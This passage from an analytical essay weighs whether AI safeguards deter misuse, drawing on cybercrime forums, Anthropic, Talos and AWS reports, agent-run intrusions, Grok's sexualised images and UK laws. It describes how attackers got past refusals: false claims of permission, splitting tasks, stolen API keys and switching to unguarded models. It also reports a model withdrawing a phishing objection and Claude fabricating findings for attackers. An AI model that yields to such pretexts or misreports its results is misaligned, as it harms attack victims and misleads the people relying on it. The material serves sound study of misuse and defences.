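That argument is reasonable for beginners, who ask for help in public, but much weaker for people who already make good money from crime. One forum member, writing about AI-generated influencers, said that the few who succeed would never want to draw attention. Successful criminals may also prefer the invitation-only groups and private chats that the study leaves out, and some of the trade may have moved to Telegram and Discord.

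Falling interest in a tool is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the tool failed or that using it became routine. Threads about writing articles automatically became less common over time, and the researchers suggest that members had worked out how to do it and no longer needed to ask. Threads about criminal chatbots also became less common, but there the researchers conclude that the products were disappointing. Both explanations are plausible, since members reported successes with automatic article writing and complained about the chatbots.

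Anthropic and Cisco Talos study what attackers do rather than what they post, and both draw more worrying conclusions about AI agents.

### Stolen and resold access

An offender who wants to use a strong model without being identified can use somebody else's account. Hughes and colleagues describe a forum trade in such accounts, but many buyers wanted to pay less or had reached their usage limits, so not all of the trade is evidence of people avoiding bans.

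Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a more organised market. Some criminal groups now concentrate on stealing customers' logins and API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Brokers buy this access and supply it to resellers, who use up one stolen key after another. An attacker with a stolen key gets free computing, while the activity appears under the owner's name and the owner can face a large bill.

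A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. Associates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. In both cases the keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

Stolen access weakens some safeguards more than others. It largely defeats account bans, because the thief never registered and can move on to another key, and the ban cuts off a legitimate customer. It also makes monitoring harder by mixing the thief's requests with the owner's. But the requests still reach the same guarded model, so refusals and classifiers that depend on the content of a request work as before.

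Bans can work when offenders have no such supply. In October 2024, a North Korean group that tricks programmers with fake job offers opened four accounts with Anthropic. Automated checks banned two of them before the group sent any requests, and the group abandoned the other two. The bans kept the group off Claude but did not end its campaign, which other researchers say has compromised more than 140 victims.

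Buyers on the black market risk being robbed, much like the beginner who pays for a worthless fraud guide. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. Hughes and colleagues also noticed more fake offers of Claude access on the forums in 2026.

The trade also suggests how much offenders value guarded models. After stealing another company's keys, one Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Every attempt to reach the model failed. People rarely put in that much effort for something they could replace with a free download. Most key thefts are weaker evidence, because free use of an expensive service appeals even to someone whose requests the model would never refuse.

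Access alone does not make a beginner skilled. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, but he had built his own software for finding keys.

### Ransomware for people who never use a model

Beginners can avoid both the chatbot and its safeguards by buying tools that someone else made with a model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a seller based in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware. The seller had been active on Dread and other forums since at least January 2025 and charged $400 to $1,200 per package. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or fixed the harder parts of the ransomware without Claude.

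If that judgement is right, a model enabled someone with little skill to make a product that usually requires a specialist. Hughes and colleagues found no such success among beginners. Anthropic's evidence, however, is a single case. The company inferred the seller's lack of skill from conversations with Claude, and it gives no figures for sales or victims. It also publishes cases because they are unusual.

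The case exposes a gap in the forum evidence. Malicious software made with AI looks like any other to a buyer, and the seller doesn't need to explain how it was made. Hughes and colleagues found nothing serious on sale that contained AI components, only trivial products whose sellers boasted of having used AI to write them. Sundriyal and colleagues searched Dread itself for AI-related words, so they would not have counted a ransomware listing without those words. Anthropic could connect the product to a model because it had the seller's conversations.

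Claude's safeguards could have stopped the seller but not the buyers, who never sent it a request. If 30 people buy the ransomware and none could have written it, stopping the seller would deprive all 30 of the product, while refusing to help each buyer individually would achieve nothing. In practice, some of them would buy from a competitor, as Blackhole's customers did. The seller is also likely to be more persistent than the buyers, and so harder to stop.

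Anthropic banned the account and introduced new ways to detect people uploading, changing or generating malicious software, but it could not recall the copies already sold. Like Blackhole's leaked code, those copies may not stay useful for long. Antivirus companies learn to recognise a program once it is in circulation, and this seller apparently needed Claude to repair and improve it. But a seller who loses access to a model can try opening another account, buying stolen access or switching to an open-weight model that can do the same work.

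## Attackers who run public hacking tools with AI agents

The British ransomware seller had Claude write a program for other people to run. Other attackers have given Claude free security tools and a target, and had it carry out the attack.

Most of these tools are meant for legitimate security tests, in which companies pay specialists to break into their systems before criminals do. The specialists use free programs that list the machines on a network, check them for known flaws or try common passwords. Each program does one job, so somebody has to read its output, decide what matters, choose the next program and give it the right details. A public guide can describe these steps, but the reader still has to carry them out for every target, and few targets exactly match the guide's example.

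An agent can take over that work. Software connects the model to the hacking tools, so it can run a program and read the output. The model then decides what to run next, and continues until it succeeds or runs out of options. The programs can all be existing public tools.

An AI agent can carry out a break-in as well as explain it. Someone who asks a chatbot how a break-in works still has to do it themselves, but with an agent they may only have to name a target and approve a few decisions. An agent can also follow written notes that would confuse a beginner, so the beginner can use those notes like a packaged tool.

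A chatbot user can log off and keep the answer, but an agent that runs on a guarded model has to go back to it at every step, perhaps thousands of times. The developer therefore has many chances to notice an attack and can interrupt it by closing the account, just as shutting down a booter interrupts the attacks that rely on it.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

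People chose the targets, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. If each four-hour job needs ten minutes of review, one person can keep 24 such jobs running.

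The group relied overwhelmingly on free testing tools, and the software it wrote mostly connected those tools to Claude. Although anyone can download the tools, a model that refuses to run them can still make an attack more expensive. In the simple cost model, *g*, the cost of the public route, includes the labour of the people who operate the tools, and that cost is high for 30 targets at once.

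Claude's refusal training did not prevent the campaign. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Attackers can also split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Anthropic eventually noticed the group because its activity went on for so long.

Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check every result, which takes some of the tacit knowledge that beginners lack. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it was judging 2025 models.

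### The critics' doubts

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticises Anthropic for publishing no technical traces of the campaign, so other organisations could not check whether they had been victims too. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a worried American senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

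The complaint about missing traces is fair. Without them, outsiders had to trust Anthropic on the 80 to 90% figure, and Anthropic both sells the model and promotes the idea that its safeguards are necessary. Anthropic's later report, from September 2026, lists attackers' server addresses and other traces. Microsoft had described one of the methods in that report two months earlier, so Anthropic is not the only source for that case.

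TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports a different objection from Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group. He refused to believe that attackers could get things out of the models that nobody else could, and asked why the models would give them what they wanted 90% of the time. But the 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work the agent did, not the share of requests it accepted. A high acceptance rate would not be surprising either, since the models Campbell and colleagues tested helped with nearly nine in ten of the student defenders' prompts.

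*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports other researchers' arguments that agents could not yet complete long tasks without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools did. It also includes the point that defenders already know how to deal with familiar tools. The first argument is weaker now, since an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without anyone directing it to. The point about familiar tools has held up better. Most of GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets are not on the list of confirmed break-ins, possibly because of ordinary defences. Nobody knows how many of them a human team with the same tools would have broken into.

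### Criminals, students and an activist

By September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated. GTG-1002 had to build its own connecting software, but in less than a year other people had published packages that do much the same for anyone who downloads them. Several of the newer operations used these packages or modified versions of them.

Some of the clearest examples come from associates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. One of them broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The attacker also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let a program into an account without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this. In another break-in, an attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about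 three hours.

The activist who attacked European political organisations with stolen keys worked alone. He took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, some of which showed people's political opinions. He then combined them with older leaks, tens of millions of rows in all, and published a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to the movement. Building such a site would once have taken several programmers.

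Skilled groups also used agents to save labour. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates kept agents searching for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one search found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malicious programs against security products and rewrite any that the products detected. Blackhole's customers had paid rent partly for this kind of upkeep.

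The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw, and got into at least four websites through it. Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. That is true of the general kinds of attack, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, but it understates how new some of the attacks were.

The report's cases only weakly support its claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One of the students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The activist had written his own scanning software, and the Russian group appears to work for a state. The cases do show one person or a small team doing work that used to need many people. But people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them, and several of the most serious break-ins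 came from operations in which a person directed every step. Anthropic also says it selected the most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to what the average offender achieves.

### Six hundred firewalls

A case Amazon reported is better evidence about attackers of modest skill. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Firewalls control traffic between a network and the internet. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans and tools, along with victims' data, on a server the attacker had left open to the public.

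The firewalls' owners had left the login pages reachable from the internet and protected them only with weak passwords, so the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker used AI models from at least two companies to plan the campaign, write a large collection of scripts and run well-known free tools inside the victims' networks. The attacker once gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get further in. The request looked clearly malicious, but AWS does not report that the model refused it.

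The attacker's notes also record repeated failures. Attacks failed when the victim had installed updates or closed unneeded connections, and the attacker could not repair attack code or improvise when the AI's plan did not fit the target. AWS says the attacker then moved on to easier victims. The attacker still copied complete password databases from several organisations and targeted their backups, which attackers often do before deploying ransomware.

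AWS judges that a campaign on this scale would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team, but this may overstate how much the models helped. Free scripts for trying common passwords on exposed login pages existed long before chatbots. The models probably made more difference after the first login, when the attacker had hundreds of unfamiliar networks to sort through.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

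*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, gives a broader view than single cases can. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched what each account had done to a public catalogue of attack techniques. They left out banned accounts whose activity they could not describe in enough detail.

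Most of these 832 people wanted help with preparation. In total, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malicious software, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters associates did.

Very little of the software did anything new. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique that attackers had sought AI help with. The median was 55. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one known program. Anthropic supplied the data from 11 months of the same study, so this is a second analysis of one company's banned users, not an independent check.

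Claude may have added something here, although 1a3orn's principle of substitution would suggest that it added next to nothing. A technique can be common knowledge while the available programs that use it are out of date, like Blackhole's leaked code. That helps explain why so many of the banned users wanted their programs disguised. A new program that uses an old technique is worth money to an attacker, and a model can write one quickly.

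Old techniques also keep working because victims are slow to fix known flaws. In 2025, according to Verizon's data, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the American government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before. The median fix took 43 days, so an attacker who can work through a list of known flaws in hours has little need for an unknown one.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which added up how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This rise, the study's most quoted result, is less alarming than it sounds because the score measures how worrying a case looks and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The researchers accept that better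 detection may explain part of the rise.

Nearly all of the change seems to have been from low to medium. *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, a blog post on the Verizon report, reports that under 1% of the 793 users it covers had high or critical scores. The average score across the whole study was 46.8, so if many accounts were close to the boundary, a small increase could have moved them to medium.

There is some sign, however, of a real shift toward using Claude after breaking into a network. Between the two halves of the year, its use to list the accounts on a network increased by 8.9%, while its use for phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, fell by 8.6%. These changes are modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

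### What attackers' own logs show

Anthropic can only study the misuse it catches, but Cisco Talos found another source of evidence. Programming agents keep logs of the user's requests on the user's machine, and some attackers accidentally left these logs where anyone could read them. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed a collection of them from several companies' products and concluded that safeguards gave little protection. Most of the time, attackers got the model to go ahead by telling it that they had permission, and they rarely needed a clever trick.

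One man was preparing to email tens of millions of addresses under the name of a social site that many of the recipients had never joined. The model objected that this was close to phishing. He replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site, and the model withdrew its objection and supplied its own innocent explanation for why the files had other companies' names on them.

A Brazilian operator had more mixed results. The model refused to attack a live website without written permission, and refused to make a form for stealing passwords. But in other conversations, it helped after the operator briefly claimed to own the target. In one, it tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked.

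Some refusals came too late or only led the attacker to switch models. One model objected to a denial-of-service tool after the operator had already finished building it. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model with safeguards to look for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The refusal delayed him, but he then switched to a model without safeguards and got what he wanted, including one app's database of more than 1,300 users.

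Biasini does not report how many logs Talos collected or how often the models refused. The collection may make safeguards look weaker than they are, because an attacker whose first request the model firmly refused might leave a short log or none, while one the model helped would leave a long log full of incriminating detail. The logs do show that simple lies worked on several companies' models.

These logs can be reconciled with Campbell and colleagues' finding that models refused more often when students said they had permission. Even the students who mentioned their role got help with about 78% of their prompts. The study also looked at responses to individual prompts, whereas an attacker can claim permission after a refusal and keep arguing.

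### Talos and the forum study

Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards caused useful friction, while Talos concluded that safeguards accomplished little. The conclusions differ partly because the two groups studied different people. Hughes and colleagues studied a forum, where people post when something has gone wrong, so they saw complaints from people a model had blocked. The Talos logs came from people who were already using agents on real projects and mostly getting answers.

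Much of the forum talk about safeguards concerned tricks for making a chatbot produce openly criminal material, while many of the attackers in the Talos logs asked for security testing, which professionals request every day. Biasini told Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that this is difficult for the models to handle, because they have to serve people who look for flaws for a living. A safeguard can be fairly good at stopping openly criminal requests but poor at stopping attackers who ask for security testing.

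The age of the evidence also matters. Most of the threads that Hughes and colleagues read closely come from the years before 2026, when members mainly talked to chatbots. At least some of the Talos logs are more recent, and they involve agents that run programs themselves.

The studies also counted different things as success. Talos asked whether the model complied and whether the attacker ended up with a working tool. Hughes and colleagues asked whether AI had changed how cybercrime works as a business. The case of the man who tried 1.9 million passwords is a failure of safeguards by the first standard, but he would not count as a successful criminal by the second. The two studies largely agree about beginners, since both found people who could get a model to write something but could not turn it into a working operation.

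### How much skill still matters

Talos found that what attackers could achieve with AI depended largely on their existing skill, but Guru and colleagues found that skill was a weak predictor of risk. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of their risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

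Much of this disagreement comes from the score, which counts how much the model contributed and includes possible as well as actual damage. A beginner who leaves everything to Claude may well score higher on contribution than an expert who asks for one difficult piece of code. The sample probably weakens the link further, because people who gave up quickly left too little activity for the researchers to include. Talos looked at what attackers ended up with, where experience makes a visible difference.

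The firewall attacker's case fits both findings. Someone of low to medium skill got into hundreds of devices, which would once have suggested a capable team, but got stuck when a victim had installed its updates. Because of models, attackers now seem to need less skill to start many attacks at once than to rescue one that has gone wrong. That could change as models improve, since an agent that can diagnose its own failures would supply the missing skill too.

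The attackers who gain most from an agent are not necessarily the most dangerous. When a safeguard makes the model refuse, a moderately skilled attacker may lose most of their capacity, while an expert loses only time. Moderately skilled attackers can still do a lot of damage because so many organisations protect their firewalls with weak passwords.

### Refusals, monitoring and bans

The evidence on agents shows where each safeguard took effect and what the attacker did next. Like the forum study, it does not compare attacks with and without safeguards.

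Refusals had the least effect in these cases. They delayed some attackers, led at least one to switch models, and prevented a few specific acts. They hindered people more if those people could not explain themselves. Talos describes would-be bug hunters who were apparently hoping for reward money. Models repeatedly asked them for proof of permission. Some got further just by repeating that they were hunting for bugs, but others did not. An honest beginner would have faced the same questions and might have been less willing to lie.

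Monitoring worked better because an agent generates so much activity. At its peak, GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests, sometimes several a second, which no human user could do. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and warning the victims, but by then the group had broken into several organisations. An investigation that long is also far too slow to stop an attacker who can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours.

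The bans cut the attackers off from their AI agent but did not remove them from networks they had already entered. There is evidence that GTG-1002 had passed its access to victims' networks on to other teams for longer-term spying. Anthropic's warning probably helped those victims more than the ban did. Guru and colleagues do not say what happened to the people behind the 832 accounts, so their study cannot show how many gave up.

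Anthropic has since added automatic checks to its most capable models that block requests for activities such as ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme for work that looks dangerous but may be legitimate. Verification is a sensible answer to the problem seen in both the Talos logs and the student defenders' experience, because it replaces an unsupported claim of permission with some evidence. It will help only if it is quick enough for people like Hugging Face's staff, who needed assistance during a break-in.

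### No attacks found on the most guarded models

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable and most heavily guarded models. All the cases it found involved the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful hacking tasks. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that simple tricks that worked on GLM 5.3 failed against guarded Claude models, which also suggests that safeguards make misuse harder.

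There are other possible reasons. Few people could use Mythos. In June 2026, Anthropic was still studying its hacking abilities with selected partners before any wider release, so restricted access may have prevented more misuse than the classifiers did. Attackers may also not have needed a stronger model. If weak passwords and old flaws are enough to get into hundreds of networks, Opus or even Haiku is capable enough. Finally, Anthropic can only report the misuse it found, and people who can get past the strongest safeguards may also be the best at avoiding detection.

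Lack of access cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic found one group illicitly copying the outputs of a Fable or Mythos model. Lack of interest cannot be the whole explanation either, because one criminal tried hard to reach an unreleased Claude model. To separate the effect of the safeguards from these other factors, Anthropic would have to publish how many hacking requests these models received and blocked. Many blocked requests would suggest that the safeguards were holding attackers back, while few would suggest that most attackers had not tried.

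## Sexual images made with AI

Anthropic's strongest safeguards are hard to judge from outside, but the effect of a missing safeguard is easier to see with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, Grok began altering photographs of real people for anyone who asked on X, Musk's social network. It posted the results publicly, so researchers could count them, and millions were sexual. Other tools for making such images had existed for about six years, so if public alternatives make safeguards pointless, Grok should have had little effect on how many of these images were made.

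### Six years of other tools

An app released in 2019 made fake nude images from ordinary photographs. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), it could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. Larger models in the 2020s made such images realistic.

Some people turned this into a business. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, summarises the first systematic audit of commercial "nudification" websites, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The auditors examined 20 sites that handled the whole process for the customer.

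Others gave the tools away. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) reports almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that imitate identifiable people on two popular repositories of AI models. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many were openly meant for making sexual images. The repositories' rules banned these variants, and a consumer-grade computer was enough to make one.

These figures show how much was on offer, but they don't measure how many images people made. A model variant can sit unused in a repository for years, just as a fraud guide can on a dark-web market. Still, anyone who looked for a tool in 2025 could find one, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* calls the barrier to making such images "remarkably low".

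The websites are easier to disrupt than the downloads. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* maps the companies that this trade relies on, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors. A paid site, like a booter, needs several of them to keep finding and charging customers. Once somebody has downloaded a model variant, they can use it without any of these companies.

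### A dollar an image

In the spring of 2023, a member of a cybercrime forum that Hughes and colleagues studied offered to make fake nude images of women for $1 each. Packages of 10, 50 and 90 images cost $8, $40 and $75. The seller claimed to have built the AI system that made the images with three partners.

Hughes and colleagues argue that people would not pay for such images if they could easily make them, and that safeguards on mainstream models must be part of the reason they can't. They suggest tracking these prices over time to measure how well some safeguards work. If a popular chatbot started making the images for free, few people would keep paying a stranger a dollar for them. Outsiders can also see the prices, but they usually can't see the requests a company blocks.

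A falling price would be hard to interpret, though. Competition between sellers, cheaper computing or better open-weight models could each lower it even if the safeguards on mainstream models did not weaken. A police crackdown could raise it. Subtracting the price of an ordinary AI image would at least remove the cost of computing. If an ordinary image cost five cents and a forbidden one a dollar, the other 95 cents would reflect safeguards, legal risk and the seller's profit, in unknown proportions.

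The measure would also need records of real sales over several years. A single advert gives only an asking price, and sellers of illicit chatbots often took buyers' money and delivered nothing.

Grok offers a way to test the idea. If people used it in place of the paid services, those services should have lost customers or cut their prices in January 2026. No study seems to have checked whether either happened.

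### Counting Grok's images

X introduced the feature on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could ask Grok's account to alter somebody's photograph, and Grok posted the result publicly in the comments. Many asked it to undress women, put them in swimwear or pose them sexually. Some did the same with photographs of children.

There are two main estimates of how many sexual images resulted. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimates that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

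The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. It used AI to help classify them and counted 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok made about 4.6 million images in that period, so the group estimated that about 3 million were sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rate as 190 a minute and includes CCDH's estimate that 23,000 of the images showed children.

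The two estimates are closer than they look because the New York Times counted only women, while CCDH also counted men and children. CCDH's figure for women alone was almost two million.

With a random sample of 20,000 images, chance should shift the 65% by no more than one percentage point, or about 46,000 images. The estimate for children is less certain because it comes from only about 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. Sorting mistakes could affect both estimates more than chance does, since somebody has to judge what counts as sexualised and how old a person looks.

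CCDH did not assess whether the people in the pictures had agreed to the changes, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves. The totals also don't show how many people made the images or how many appeared in them, so one man could have made hundreds of images of one woman.

About a million of the images apparently showed men, a far larger share than among Hawkins's model variants. Perhaps people use a tool that takes no effort for more jokes and experiments, as well as more harassment, but this is only a guess without information about consent.

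### Missing safeguards or a large audience

At the forum seller's prices, three million images would have cost between $2.4 million and $3 million. It's hard to believe the same users would have spent that much in eleven days, so most of the images would probably not have existed without Grok. The comparison is rough, because some of Grok's images were milder than what the paid sites sell, and people with suitable computers could already make images for free.

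The timing supports the same conclusion. The paid sites and downloadable models were available in both November 2025 and January 2026, and neither public attitudes nor open-weight models change much in a week. But this is a weaker natural experiment than the spread of the car thefts, because Rollins could compare Kias with other makes and one city with another. Nobody measured how many images people were making elsewhere before Grok, or whether that number fell when Grok became available.

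In the simple cost model, a surge like this means that many people were willing to act only once it took almost no effort. Finding a website and paying a dollar had been enough to put them off. The case therefore supports Alexander's view of small obstacles.

However, Grok removed other obstacles besides the refusal. Someone who used a paid site had to find it, pay, save the image and post it somewhere people would see it. On X, a user could get the image made and posted in one public conversation, often underneath the victim's own post, and at first this was free.

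Each request also advertised the practice, because anyone scrolling past could see that Grok would make the images, how to ask for them, and how much attention the result received. The car-theft videos had spread in the same way.

Hughes and colleagues add that the product was promoted as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions, and that a misogynistic culture on X was partly to blame. Users may have taken the promotion as permission. If so, refusals would have done some good just by showing users that the company disapproved, even users who knew of another tool.

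The missing safeguards and the platform each multiplied the other's effect, so there is probably no sensible way to attribute a percentage of the surge to each. All of these images had to come from Grok, so an effective refusal would have stopped nearly all of them, however large the audience was. But without X, the same unguarded model would have been another nudification tool that people had to seek out.

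Grok's separate app lacked the same safeguard but had no public conversation around it, so it could have helped to separate the effect of the missing safeguard from that of the audience. According to Engadget, the app reportedly kept undressing people in images after X had restricted the feature on the social network. If the app's users made sexual images at close to the earlier rate on X, the audience mattered less than it seems. CCDH's estimate covers only images on X, so it can't show whether they did.

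### Restrictions and new laws

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on using it to undress people five days later. Particle.news also lists a ban on editing real people into revealing clothes and a block on the feature where it is illegal.

Charging for access adds a step and leaves a payment record, which should deter many casual users. But a charge alone just turns a free nudification tool into a paid one, and many paid ones already existed. CCDH's sample ends on the day the charge began, so it cannot show how far the number of images fell.

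X could at least change what Grok did for all its users at once, which nobody can do with model variants people have already downloaded.

In Britain, new offences concerning intimate images came into force on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*. Parliament had passed them in June 2025, months before the Grok affair. A second law followed in April. It requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, including sexual deepfakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid report, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

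The 48-hour rule should limit how long an image circulates, but the victim has to discover and report it first. A safeguard on the model acts earlier, before an image can circulate. At 190 a minute, Grok would have made about 547,000 more sexualised images in 48 hours.

The April law also bans tools made for creating fake intimate images. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) notes that these offences apply to companies as well as individuals. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offences. The ban targets the paid sites and model variants that a chatbot's refusal cannot affect, although sellers abroad may be hard to prosecute.

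### Guides to making child abuse images

For images of children, Britain has gone further and made it a crime to possess the instructions. The *Serious Crime Act 2015* made it an offence to have any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. The government's *Fact sheet* on the offence explains that the National Crime Agency had found detailed written advice of this kind, which was then legal to possess.

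The 2015 law did not cover guides to making abuse images with AI, because its definition of abuse left out "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs but may be computer-made. Making, possessing or sharing such images was already a crime, but possessing instructions for making them was not.

In March 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, discovered a guide to misusing one mainstream image model, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Offenders had shared the guide widely on dark-web forums. In May, the IWF found a guide to adapting models for such misuse. That November, the IWF's *Criminal Justice Bill briefing* (2023) warned Parliament about the gap in the law.

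When a company controls a model, better safeguards can make a guide to misusing it less effective. But people who follow a guide to adapting models may no longer need a model with safeguards.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the existing offence to guidance about creating abuse images, including pseudo-photographs and other prohibited images such as drawings. Section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland, which also expressly covers guides to building AI tools for making the images. Section 75 is less clear about whether it covers such guides.

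The maximum sentence is three years in prison. People have a defence if they had a legitimate reason for having the guide, if they had not looked at it and had no reason to suspect what it was, or if somebody sent it to them without being asked and they did not keep it for unreasonably long. In Scotland, companies that host a guide without knowing about it commit no offence, provided they remove it promptly once they find out.

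The Act punishes tools more severely than guides. Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed for abuse images carries up to five years in prison. Police Professional's *New laws to crack down on AI-generated child sex abuse materials* reports that Britain will be the first country with such an offence. The heavier sentence makes sense because a finished tool spares its user most of the work that a guide only describes.

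None of these provisions took effect when the Act became law. Most of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* starts only when ministers set a date, under its commencement rules. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now* describes a first batch of measures, with others left for later. In late August 2026, the official text still marked the sections on guides and on tools for making child abuse images as not in force. The gap in the 2015 offence will remain until section 75 takes effect.

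### What a law against guides can reach

Once in force, the offence will cover cases that an AI company's refusals cannot prevent, such as when someone saves a guide on a laptop and runs an open-weight model without ever contacting the company. Police will be able to charge the laptop's owner without proving that the owner made any images. They will also be able to charge someone who collects guides to pass on to many others.

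But police first have to find the guide. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions for possession of a paedophile manual* lists between 10 and 30 charges a year under the existing offence from 2016 to 2021, 103 in all. These are charges, not convictions, and one defendant can face several. The number may be low because few people have such guides, because few get caught, or because prosecutors prefer to charge them over images found on the same computer. Whatever the reason, a law used this rarely will probably help investigations already under way more than it deters offenders at home. A chatbot's refusal also hinders people the police would never have found.

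Better tools may have done more than written guides to increase the supply of these images. According to the factsheet, the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before. The guides had been circulating since 2023, whereas AI video improved dramatically in 2025. The count includes only videos the charity found, so some of the increase could come from better searching.

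The case against restricting guides is weaker here than it was for exploit code, where secrecy also hurts the people who have to fix the flaw. Hardly anyone has an honest use for a guide to making abuse images, and the defence of legitimate reason covers those who do, such as investigators. With so few legitimate users, a developer can make a model refuse very readily with little risk of turning them away, as happened to the student defenders.

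The main people with an honest need are those who test the safeguards. According to the government's announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, developers could not safely test whether their models would produce abuse images, because creating one was a crime even in a test. They could train a model to refuse but could not lawfully measure how often it failed to refuse. The 2026 Act lets ministers authorise suitable organisations to run these tests.

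## How far written instructions carry a novice in biology and terrorism

A teenager could copy a car-theft video within minutes, and Grok's users only had to type a sentence, but weapons are harder to make. Written instructions for some weapons have been public for decades, yet someone who has read them may still be unable to follow them. If an AI model can help that person follow them, its safeguards matter even when the instructions are easy to find. Researchers have recently started testing whether models can give this help to people with little or no training.

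### Manuals and practice

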